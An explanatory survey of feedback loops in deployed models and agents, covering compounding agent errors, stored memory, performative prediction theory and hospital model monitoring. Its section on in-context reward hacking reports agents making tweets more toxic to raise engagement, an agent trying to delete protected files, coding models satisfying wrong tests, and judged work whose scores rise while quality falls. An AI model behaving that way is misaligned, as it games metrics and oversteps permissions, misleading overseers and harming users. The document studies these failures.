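An agent's own earlier messages are the simplest kind of data it creates for itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these messages with a deliberately simple task. They gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

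Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on. If mistakes were independent and a model got 99% of steps right, it would have about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, but its accuracy on each step would stay at 99%. Even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

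Long conversations are difficult for models, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the history. They replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a faultless history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to length, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Because the experimenters set the error rate, this is stronger evidence that early mistakes cause later ones than a correlation between the two would be. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors.

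Larger models were still affected by their earlier mistakes, but "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, were not. This effect may therefore matter less for agents built on thinking models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) examines a counter that a model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the counter far more than it harmed the model's processing of each step's own input.

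### Feedback and in-context reward hacking

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes how a language model that receives feedback on its work can cause increasing harm over several rounds as it pursues a stated goal, with no change to its weights. *LCO* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026) recounts two cases from that paper. In one, an agent based on GPT-4 revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In the other, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

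Wan and colleagues reran the tweet task on the same topics with those two models and two newer ones. They also tested the agents on tasks with simulated tools, where an agent could leak private data or lose money. The table shows the results for agents with no added safety method.

| Model | Runs in which toxicity grew over successive tweets | Rate of unsafe behaviour in tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
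| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

Even with no trend, toxicity would probably grow in about half the runs, so the count for GPT-3.5 alone is not strong evidence of one. But the average trend was statistically significant for all four models. The tool tasks are weaker evidence of a feedback loop, since the rate counts unsafe behaviour without showing that it increased from one step to the next. The tweets also had no real audience. GPT-3.5 estimated their engagement, so we don't know what real readers would have rewarded.

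Wan and colleagues reduced the harm without retraining the model. In their method, the model lists safety constraints before it starts, then generates, combines and rewrites several candidate answers and chooses among them. With this method, toxicity grew in 37% of GPT-4's runs instead of 76%. We should expect some improvement, because the method uses a toxicity score to choose among the candidates.

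All four models are old by now, but *COBALT* (2026) finds considerable in-context reward hacking in models that were the latest in early 2026. The models wrote code and revised it over several turns, and some of the test cases they received as feedback were wrong. They could change only their own code, not the tests, and they still departed from the intended behaviour to satisfy the incorrect tests.

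A monitor that relies on the same feedback as the agent may miss problems with the agent's work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its work and another model judged it. The judge's score could keep rising while the actual quality of the work fell. If a bank let an agent rewrite its payment reminders based on an automated rating, and tracked the same rating on a dashboard, the dashboard would show an improvement even if the agent had only learned to exploit flaws in the rating.

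### Stored memory and written records

Many agents keep records of their tasks after a conversation ends and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents: one that answers questions about health records by writing code, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a very similar output. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent is likely to copy the error and store it again.

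Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what an agent stores in memory. The first kept a small, fixed set of correct examples. The second stored everything the agent did. The third stored what a language model judged acceptable, and the fourth stored only outputs that matched the known right answer.

| What the agent stores | Health records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
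|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than learning nothing in the first two tasks and made almost no difference in the third. The language-model judge helped a great deal with health records, but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with no new memories. Only the strict rule improved all three agents, and it used known answers in place of a human checker. A bank's agent would often have to wait months for such answers, and might never get them for rejected applicants.

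Some agents also write general rules from their experience and save them for later. Wang and colleagues describe how a mistaken rule might return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule, so its record of the task contains the resulting mistakes. After the rule is deleted, the agent draws lessons from that record and writes the rule again. To find out why the rule came back, an engineer would need to know what the agent had retrieved for each task as well as what it did.

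Instead of storing the guidance it derives from records of past tasks, an agent can keep only the records and discard the guidance after each task. This approach was tested with three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science tasks. After ten rounds of experience, agents that derived guidance and then discarded it succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored only records succeeded on 53.5%, and agents that stored only rules on 49.0%. Storing both gave 49.3%, so adding rules to the records lowered the average. Memory was still useful overall, since the basic agent without it averaged about 41%.

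A more direct comparison had the agent write guidance in the same way each time and varied only whether it saved the guidance. Saving it lowered the success rate in all four settings. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, and the smallest was from 96.0% to 92.7%. This is good evidence that saved rules can do harm. The evidence that agents regenerate their old errors is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found only an association between flawed earlier rules and flawed later ones, and a difficult type of task could produce both.

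Files and databases can carry errors in the same way, and can pass them from one agent to another. Suppose the bank's collections agent phones a customer who is in hospital, gets no answer, and writes "unwilling to engage" in the customer's file. A month later the credit agent retrieves the file and lowers the customer's limit. The customer then misses a payment that the old limit would have covered, which appears to confirm the note. Neither agent has retrained, and a check of either one alone would find that it responded reasonably to the information it had. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that errors can pass through several agents in this way, although they support their framework only with a simulation.

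Evidence from live agents is beginning to appear. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a two-week live laboratory study in which corruption spread between agents through shared communication channels. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents' messages had become inputs to other agents on a large scale.

### "No retraining, so no drift"

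Fixing an agent's weights only partly prevents drift. Without retraining, the agent's past decisions cannot change its weights. If it also starts each task with the same instructions and no memory, it will respond to a given input much as it did on its first day, apart from random variation and any changes to its tools.

But an agent's inputs can change even when its weights are fixed. If the bank's collections agent were a simple script that phoned every late customer, customers would still learn to ignore it. If the agent has a memory, its response to the same customer can change as well. To test agents at a fixed point, Wang and colleagues had to freeze the stored records, the rules and the logs that guided retrieval, as well as the weights. A bank would need to save all of these together to check whether its agent still behaves as it did when the bank approved it. It would also need to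 know whether the language model's supplier has changed the weights, which, as Narayanan and Nagaraj point out, can happen without any decision by the bank.

Fixed weights make some drift easier to reverse. Clearing a conversation removes the errors in it, and restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory removes whatever it has stored since. Neither step undoes what the agent has done outside its own memory. For example, the note about the customer in hospital remains in the file, and other customers still don't answer the phone.

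## When does the loop settle, and when does it run away?

When customers respond to a bank's model, each retraining changes the records that the next version will learn from. These changes may shrink with each round until the model stops changing, or they may grow.

The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which the loop settles and conditions under which it runs away. Risk(θ, θ′) is the average loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ causes. Retraining replaces the current model θₜ with the θ that minimises Risk(θ, θₜ). A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest risk of any model on the data it causes, so retraining would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, Risk(θ, θ), of all the models the bank could deploy.

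Suppose a lender predicts its average loss per loan, in dollars. When it predicts a higher loss, it charges higher fees, which push some borrowers into default. If it predicts p, the average loss is 10 + e × p, where e is the extra loss that each predicted dollar causes. The lender starts by predicting 0, and at each retraining it predicts the average loss it has just observed.

| e | First five predictions | What happens |
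|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | They settle at 20 |
| 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | They rise by 10 every time |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | They rise by more every time |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | They settle at about 6.67 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | They swing more and more widely |

When e is 0.5, each retraining halves the distance to the final value, so the predictions are 20 below it, then 10, then 5. When e is 1.2, a prediction of −50 would still come true, but each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. When e is exactly 1, no prediction comes true. A negative e describes a self-negating loop, in which the lender helps borrowers it expects to lose money on. This loop can also run away if the help is strong enough.

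Real losses can't grow forever, because a borrower can't default on more than the whole loan. A real lender would reach some limit, such as a fee that nobody will pay. Similarly, the patrols in the urn model stopped shifting only once one district had nearly all of them.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their main condition concerns *sensitivity*, written ε, which is the most the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. They measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In the lender's case, ε is the absolute value of e.

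They also need two conditions on the loss function. *Strong convexity* means that the loss has an upward curvature of at least γ whatever the data, which guarantees a single best model. *Smoothness* means that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β as the data or the model change.

By the theorem, if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error (y − p)², γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the sensitivity ε is below 1, which is consistent with the table.

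The proof is a contraction argument. Take any two models that are a distance d apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they cause are at most εd apart. Suppose the bank now retrains on each of these two data sets. Moving from one data set to the other changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Strong convexity means that the slope changes by at least γ for every unit the model moves, so the best model has to move by at most βεd/γ to bring the slope back to zero. If G(θ) is the model that results from retraining on the data θ causes, then:

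‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that repeated retraining moves every other model towards it.

A loop that meets this condition can still settle slowly. With e at 0.5, the gap between the lender's prediction and the stable one shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after seven retrainings. With e at 0.9, that takes 44 retrainings, or 11 years if the lender retrains every quarter. The stable prediction would also be 100 instead of 20.

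Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions is dropped. In the lender example, sensitivity is too high once e reaches 1. For an example without strong convexity, suppose a system chooses a number between −1 and 1, and its loss is that number times an outcome. The best choice is −1 if the outcome is even slightly positive, and 1 if it is even slightly negative. If the outcome is a fraction of the system's previous choice, the system will jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small the fraction is. An agent that makes all-or-nothing choices can therefore be unstable even when people hardly respond to it.

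A response that jumps at a threshold violates the sensitivity condition. No forecast could be correct for the bank that tightened its limits at a forecast of 5%, so retraining would alternate forever between forecasts of 3% and 7%.

A loop that exceeds the bound can still settle. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 people from a public credit data set. People could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming any less likely to default. Full retraining met the theoretical condition only at the weakest response they tested, ε = 0.01. Retraining by small steps has a stricter condition, which none of the tested responses met, yet it still settled when the response was weak. Both methods failed to settle when the response was strong. The bound is probably too conservative for a bank to use it to find its own limit.

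It also assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution. With a finite sample in each round, the guarantee requires a sensitivity below half the original limit, and the model ends up only near the stable one. The number of records needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. With ten variables, halving the final error could take about a thousand times as many records per round.

### Stable, optimal and good

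The lender's stable prediction is also its optimal one, but in other cases the two can differ. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Before each toss, the model receives a feature X that is either +1 or −1. It predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. If the model minimises squared error, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

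Let μ and ε both be 0.2, and consider the tosses where X is +1. The stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A team that retrained the optimal model to remove the overestimate would increase the error.

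If the coin were a borrower, the optimal model would make repayment more predictable. Krueger and colleagues found the same incentive in their simulated news recommender. A bank that wants calibrated probabilities may well prefer the stable model, even though its performative risk is higher.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. So when the data respond only weakly to the model, a bank's stable model is close to an optimal one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that without assumptions like those behind this bound, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

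An optimal model is harder to recognise than a stable one. A bank can check that a model is stable by deploying it, retraining on the resulting data and seeing whether it gets the same model back. To check that the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce if deployed. Searching by small improvements may not work, because performative risk can be non-convex even when retraining converges. Lee and Zrnic analyse a search that gives two halves of the population slightly different models and compares the losses, but its guarantee holds only if performative risk is convex.

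Even an optimal model may be bad for the people it affects. When e is 0.5, the lender eventually predicts a loss of $20 per loan, which matches the average loss. Nothing is drifting either, so an ordinary dashboard would show no problem. But the lender's own fees cause $10 of that loss. If it stopped basing them on the predicted loss, the average would fall to $10. Retraining can't discover this, because the loss function penalises wrong predictions, not defaults.

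### When the data remember earlier models

The basic theory leaves out any memory of earlier models. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, point out that a loan applicant may take months to build up a credit history in response to a new classifier. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the new model:

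dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of the data in round t, and Tr is a fixed rule for how it changes. If the new data move by at most ε for each unit of change in either the model or the previous data, and the same conditions on the loss hold, retraining converges when ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. For squared error, this lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2.

Their counterexample adapts easily to the lender. Suppose the average loss is now 10, plus 0.6 times the previous loss, plus 0.6 times the current prediction. Each effect is well below 1, but the lender always predicts the previous loss, so the two effects add up to 1.2. Its predictions again rise from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep growing.

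Waiting longer between retrainings wouldn't help this lender. If it held its prediction at p, the average loss would keep changing until it reached 25 + 1.5p. An extra dollar of predicted loss would add 60 cents to the actual loss in the first period and $1.50 in the long run. An engineer who measured the effect after one period would think the loop was safely below its limit.

Slow responses are not always so harmful. Brown and colleagues also consider a population in which some groups respond to the current model and others to earlier ones. The original condition, ε < γ/β, is then enough for the loop to settle. They tested this with three groups and the same credit data. In the runs with weaker responses, waiting for all the groups to catch up meant fewer retrainings, but retraining every round always settled sooner in calendar time. With a moderate response, the fastest group got about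 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds under either schedule.

In the same simulation, accuracy rose to a high level long before the model settled, except when the response was very strong. Steady accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a loop has settled.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) relax the assumptions about memory in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. They study algorithms that keep updating a model as data arrive, and they let the data depend in any way on the history of deployed models. This suggests some of the conditions above are needed for full retraining but not for every way of learning.

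### When an agent changes its rewards and its environment

An agent that acts over many steps can change both the rewards for its actions and what happens after them, as when customers who are late on payments stop answering the bank's calls. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extended the theory to this case in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a count of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. They assume that rewards change by at most εᵣ, and transition probabilities by at most εₚ, for each unit of change in this measure.

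These assumptions guarantee that a stable solution exists but not that retraining will find it. The total reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so the best policy can jump from one action to another, like the system that jumped between −1 and 1. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which encourages the agent to spread its actions and visits more evenly. They prove that retraining settles if the weight of the penalty, λ, is large enough:

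λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − ρ)⁴

S is the number of states, and ρ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. For an agent with only two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ would have to be about 41,000. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so a penalty of that weight would overwhelm the reward. The agent would spread out its actions almost regardless of what they earned.

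Much smaller penalties can work in practice. In a simulation by Mandal and colleagues, a learner steered an object across a grid while other agents adapted to the learner's policy and could override its moves by giving up some reward. With λ at only 1, retraining settled when the other agents' response was smooth but did not settle when it was very sharp. When the response was moderately sharp, retraining settled only if λ was large enough.

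Penalties of this kind can also make a model settle on the wrong predictions. Suppose the lender with e at 1.2 shrinks every new prediction by dividing the observed loss by 1.5. Its predictions then settle at about 33, while the average loss settles at 50. The penalty stops the runaway growth, but the lender permanently underestimates its losses.

Stable policies can also get less reward than others. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of ½. Choosing a with probability ¼ gives an average reward of ½ + ε/8, because sometimes choosing a raises the reward for b.

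Something similar could happen in debt collection if text messages worked better when customers knew that a phone call might follow. With ε at 0.2, a bank that phoned a quarter of the time would average 0.525. Its records would accurately show texts averaging 0.55 and calls only 0.45, so an agent retrained on them would stop phoning. The bank's average would then fall to 0.5, because customers would no longer expect a call.

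Later papers remove some of the limits of this theory. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of problems with very many states. When the agent learns from a finite number of records, the result also requires a coverage condition, because the agent sees the changed environment only through its own actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers users who adapt over time instead of all at once. All this work looks for stable policies, as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out before searching for an optimal one.

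### When the outside world changes too

In Lee and Zrnic's mixture of self-induced and external drift, the conditions on the loss stay the same, but the limit on sensitivity becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest external share in any period. A larger α raises this limit, so the data can respond more strongly to the model.

If the lender with e at 1.2 makes half its loans to borrowers who lose it $10 on average whatever it predicts, its overall average loss is 10 + 0.6p. The predictions then rise from 10 to 16 to 19.6 and eventually settle at 25. The other borrowers respond as strongly as before, but they now make up only half the data.

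When the outside part changes, the stable model changes too, and retraining has to track it. Lee and Zrnic measure success by *regret*, the deployed models' total extra loss compared with each period's stable model. They prove that the regret from retraining is at most a constant times the sum of two distances: how far the first model was from the first stable one, and how far the stable model has moved in total since. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly. If they change a lot in every period, the bound keeps growing and gives only a weak guarantee.

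The loop can also amplify an outside change. If the average loss on the unresponsive loans rises from $10 to $14, the lender's overall average rises by $2 at first. The lender then raises its prediction, which causes more defaults, and the average eventually settles at $30, $5 above its old level. The economy directly caused $2 of that increase, and the loop added the other $3 in response. An engineer would therefore be wrong to blame either the economy or the model for all of it.

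Lee and Zrnic tested their theory on credit records for 30,000 people, with simulated responses to the model. When the outside part varied randomly, regret was higher the longer its share stayed large. When the outside part was fixed, the opposite was true, and a large outside share helped the model settle. A bank would therefore need to know both how large the outside part is and how much it varies. Lee and Zrnic call their assumptions about the loss and the response still fairly restrictive. The simple mixture also leaves out cases where outside events change how strongly people respond.

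### Can a bank measure the sensitivity?

A bank chooses its loss function, so it can sometimes verify the conditions on curvature and slope, as with a simple credit score that has a suitable penalty. The losses used to train neural networks are generally not strongly convex in their parameters, so the basic theorem does not cover them. The population's response is harder to check. Brown and colleagues concede that there is "no clear way to verify in practice" that a fixed rule governs the response, or how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their guarantees as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world does not respond too strongly.

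Records from a single model are often not enough to estimate the response. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves this for a model that always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, when the prediction affects only the outcome. If a bank always predicts a high risk for people with low incomes, it can't tell how much of their default rate comes from low income and how much from the loan terms they got because of the prediction. The bank can sometimes separate the two, for example when its predictions contain some randomness, but only if it has recorded the predictions.

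Comparing several versions of a model gives more information. When the lender with e at 0.5 raised its prediction from 0 to 10, its average loss rose from 10 to 15, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5 if nothing else changed. But if a recession adds $2.50 to the average loss when the lender next raises its prediction, from 10 to 15, the loss rises from 15 to 20. The lender would then estimate e at 1, a value at which its predictions would never settle.

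Even a good estimate describes only the models the bank has tried, while sensitivity in the theorem is a maximum over all pairs of models. Customers who ignore small changes in their interest rate may leave in large numbers after a big one. A low estimate is therefore much better evidence about small changes to the current model than about a new design.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* also shows how the error from ignoring the response grows. If the outcome rises by e for each unit of the prediction, a model trained on data from an old policy has an extra squared error of e² times the average squared difference between the old and new policies' predictions. If e is 0.5, predictions that differ by 2 add 1 to the squared error, and predictions that differ by 4 add 4. A bank that doesn't know e can still limit this error by keeping the new predictions close to the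 old ones.

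## Why do ordinary monitoring figures mislead when decisions affect outcomes?

An organisation that can't measure how strongly people respond to its model will usually rely on figures it already collects, such as how often the model's predictions come true. These figures can mislead even if nobody retrains the model. Medicine has the clearest examples, because doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the patient's outcome.

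### A correct model that looks wrong

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of those flagged would be readmitted if the hospital did nothing more. The hospital gives each flagged patient a follow-up appointment, which reduces readmissions among them from 100 to 50.

The model predicted the risk correctly, and 50 patients stayed out of hospital because the staff acted on its predictions. This lowered the model's *precision*, the share of flagged patients who returned. The hospital's dashboard shows 25% instead of 50%, so the model seems to have become half as good.

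Now suppose that the hospital's patients change over the next two years, so that only 25% of those it flags would return without an appointment. Over the same period, the appointments stop working, perhaps because busy staff have cut them to five minutes. The share who return is still 25%, so a *control chart*, which plots a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit, would stay flat. Yet the model now predicts twice the true risk, and the hospital's 200 appointments no longer prevent any returns.

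The chart can't distinguish these situations because the observed rate combines the quality of the model with the effect of the care:

observed rate = u × (1 − a × c)

Here u is the flagged patients' risk without an appointment, a is the share of them who get one, and c is the share of returns that an appointment prevents. The formula assumes that the patients who get appointments are typical of those flagged.

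| Risk without an appointment (u) | Share who get one (a) | Returns an appointment prevents (c) | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 40% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |

The hospital can find *a* by counting its appointments. But if a patient had an appointment, nobody can observe whether he or she would have returned without one. That unobserved result is a *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened to the same case under a different action. Control charts that estimate counterfactual outcomes can separate *u* from *c*, but they need data or assumptions that an ordinary log doesn't supply.

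Counting appointments is still worthwhile, because precision depends on how many flags doctors act on. If they act on half of the flags at first and all of them later, precision falls from 37.5% to 25%, even though neither the model nor the care has changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should measure how consistently doctors follow a model's recommendations. When doctors follow them closely, an apparent loss of accuracy may mean that the model is working.

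Checking the model only on flagged patients who didn't get an appointment doesn't avoid the problem if doctors chose who got one. Say half of the flagged patients have a 60% risk of returning and half have a 40% risk, and doctors book appointments for the sicker half. The others return 40% of the time, so the model appears to overestimate the risk, although its average prediction of 50% was right for all flagged patients. Doctors may also give appointments to the few of the 800 unflagged patients who worry them most. The remaining patients are then healthier than the whole unflagged group, so the model looks better at identifying low-risk patients than it is.

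Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe both biases for a readmission model of this kind in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). They warn that a monitor may raise too many false alarms, miss real failures, or both. They also list influences that the formula leaves out. For example, emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model previously rated as high-risk, which would raise the model's precision.

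When doctors ignore some of the model's flags, a few flagged patients go untreated and can be studied, though they may not be representative. An AI agent that books the appointments itself may act on every flag, leaving no untreated flagged patients to study.

Researchers also call self-negating predictions like this one *self-defeating*. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) conclude in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that, with such predictions, the better a model and the treatment that follows it are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In the hospital example, an appointment that prevented 20% of returns would leave the precision at 40%, while one that prevented 80% would lower it to 10%. A hospital that compared its models by precision might therefore discard the most useful one.

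Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. In the records, the warning looks like a false alarm. After enough of these apparent false alarms, doctors may stop trusting the model and lose its benefit.

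### A harmful model that looks accurate

A *self-fulfilling* prediction causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a bank estimates that a group of credit card customers has a 20% risk of default, when the true risk is 10%. It cuts their credit limits, which raises the default rate to 20%. The estimate was wrong when the bank made the decision, but it will look correct in the bank's records.

A model can make accurate predictions and still lead to harmful decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everybody with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the best prospects. The model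 is correct, since patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has taken the treatment away from the patients it helped.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who survived had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

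Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, which gives an AUC of 0.60. When the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, 25 of the second group survive. The AUC rises to 0.68 even though 15 more patients die, because the gap in survival between the groups has widened.

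The readmission model's AUC, by contrast, falls after the hospital introduces the appointments. If 10% of the 800 unflagged patients return, it drops from 0.72 to 0.61, even though 50 fewer people return. A hospital that judged the two models by their change in AUC would wrongly withdraw this one and keep the other.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth, and there is one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the model, doctors treated either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, a change in the AUC reveals whether that group is doing better or worse:

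| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Treat everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good prospects | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |

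The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row and the readmission model in the bottom one. When doctors treat only patients with good prospects, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. Either the patients with poor prospects lose a treatment that may have helped them, or those with good prospects gain one, and neither change narrows the gap between the two groups. Whether the model harmed anyone then depends on the earlier practice and the effect of the treatment. The conditions don't include the model's performance on old records, so even thorough validation on those records doesn't guarantee that using the model will help.

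A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match observed rates. The same paper shows that if a model was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated after doctors begin to use it, it has not changed any group's average outcome. A calibrated model's prediction for each group equals that group's observed rate, and the prediction stays the same, so the rate must too. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or the change had no effect on its average outcome. The readmission model, which predicts a risk of 50%, could remain calibrated only if the appointments had no effect on the readmission rate. Hospitals that require a model to stay calibrated may therefore be requiring that it not change average outcomes.

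These results are exact, but the setting is narrow. Doctors rarely treat everybody or nobody, and patients and other treatments change at the same time as the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only for checking afterwards whether a model that was not properly tested may have done harm. In their simulations over a range of treatment effects, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme effects, and some did so when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how many models in use have it.

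Self-fulfilling predictions can also prevent learning when they don't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prediction *operative* if it affects only how the predicted outcome comes about. For example, doctors might withdraw a patient's life support because a model predicts death, when the patient would have died anyway. The hospital can't learn from the record whether withdrawing life support was the right decision, because the record would look the same if the patient would have recovered.

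### Retraining on patients whom the model affected

Engineers often retrain a model when its accuracy falls. In hospitals, the new model then learns from records that earlier predictions have affected. Lenert and colleagues caution that retraining may not always be the most effective response.

Suppose patients with a certain pattern of test results used to die 30% of the time, and a model warns doctors about them. The doctors intervene, and the death rate falls to 10%. A new model trained on these records will rate the pattern as a fairly weak sign of danger, even though it is still just as dangerous for untreated patients.

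In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem using 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston (Eskenazi, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports the results for three scenarios.

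| What the simulated hospital did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Used a mortality model, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Used a kidney-injury model, then trained a new mortality model | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

*Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. The researchers held sensitivity, the share of real cases the model catches, at 90%. A retrained model that has learned to underrate dangerous signs must flag more patients to catch the same share of deaths, so more of its alarms are false.

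The kidney-injury model distorted what the new mortality model learned. Doctors who prevent kidney injuries also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the relation between patients' early signs and death in the training data. Engineers who looked only at the mortality model's own history would miss this, because that model had no earlier version. A hospital that runs dozens of models would need to know which of them had affected each patient.

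The losses vary so widely partly because they depend on how doctors respond, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular records, and no hospital has confirmed its figures in practice. No updating method worked in every setting, a result that may be more useful than the loss figures. Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their retraining plan for each hospital. They also advise hospitals to record when a prediction influenced care, because most proposed corrections depend on that information.

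Retraining can also make a self-fulfilling prediction more extreme. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps doctors decide who should get ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so doctors don't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When engineers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%.

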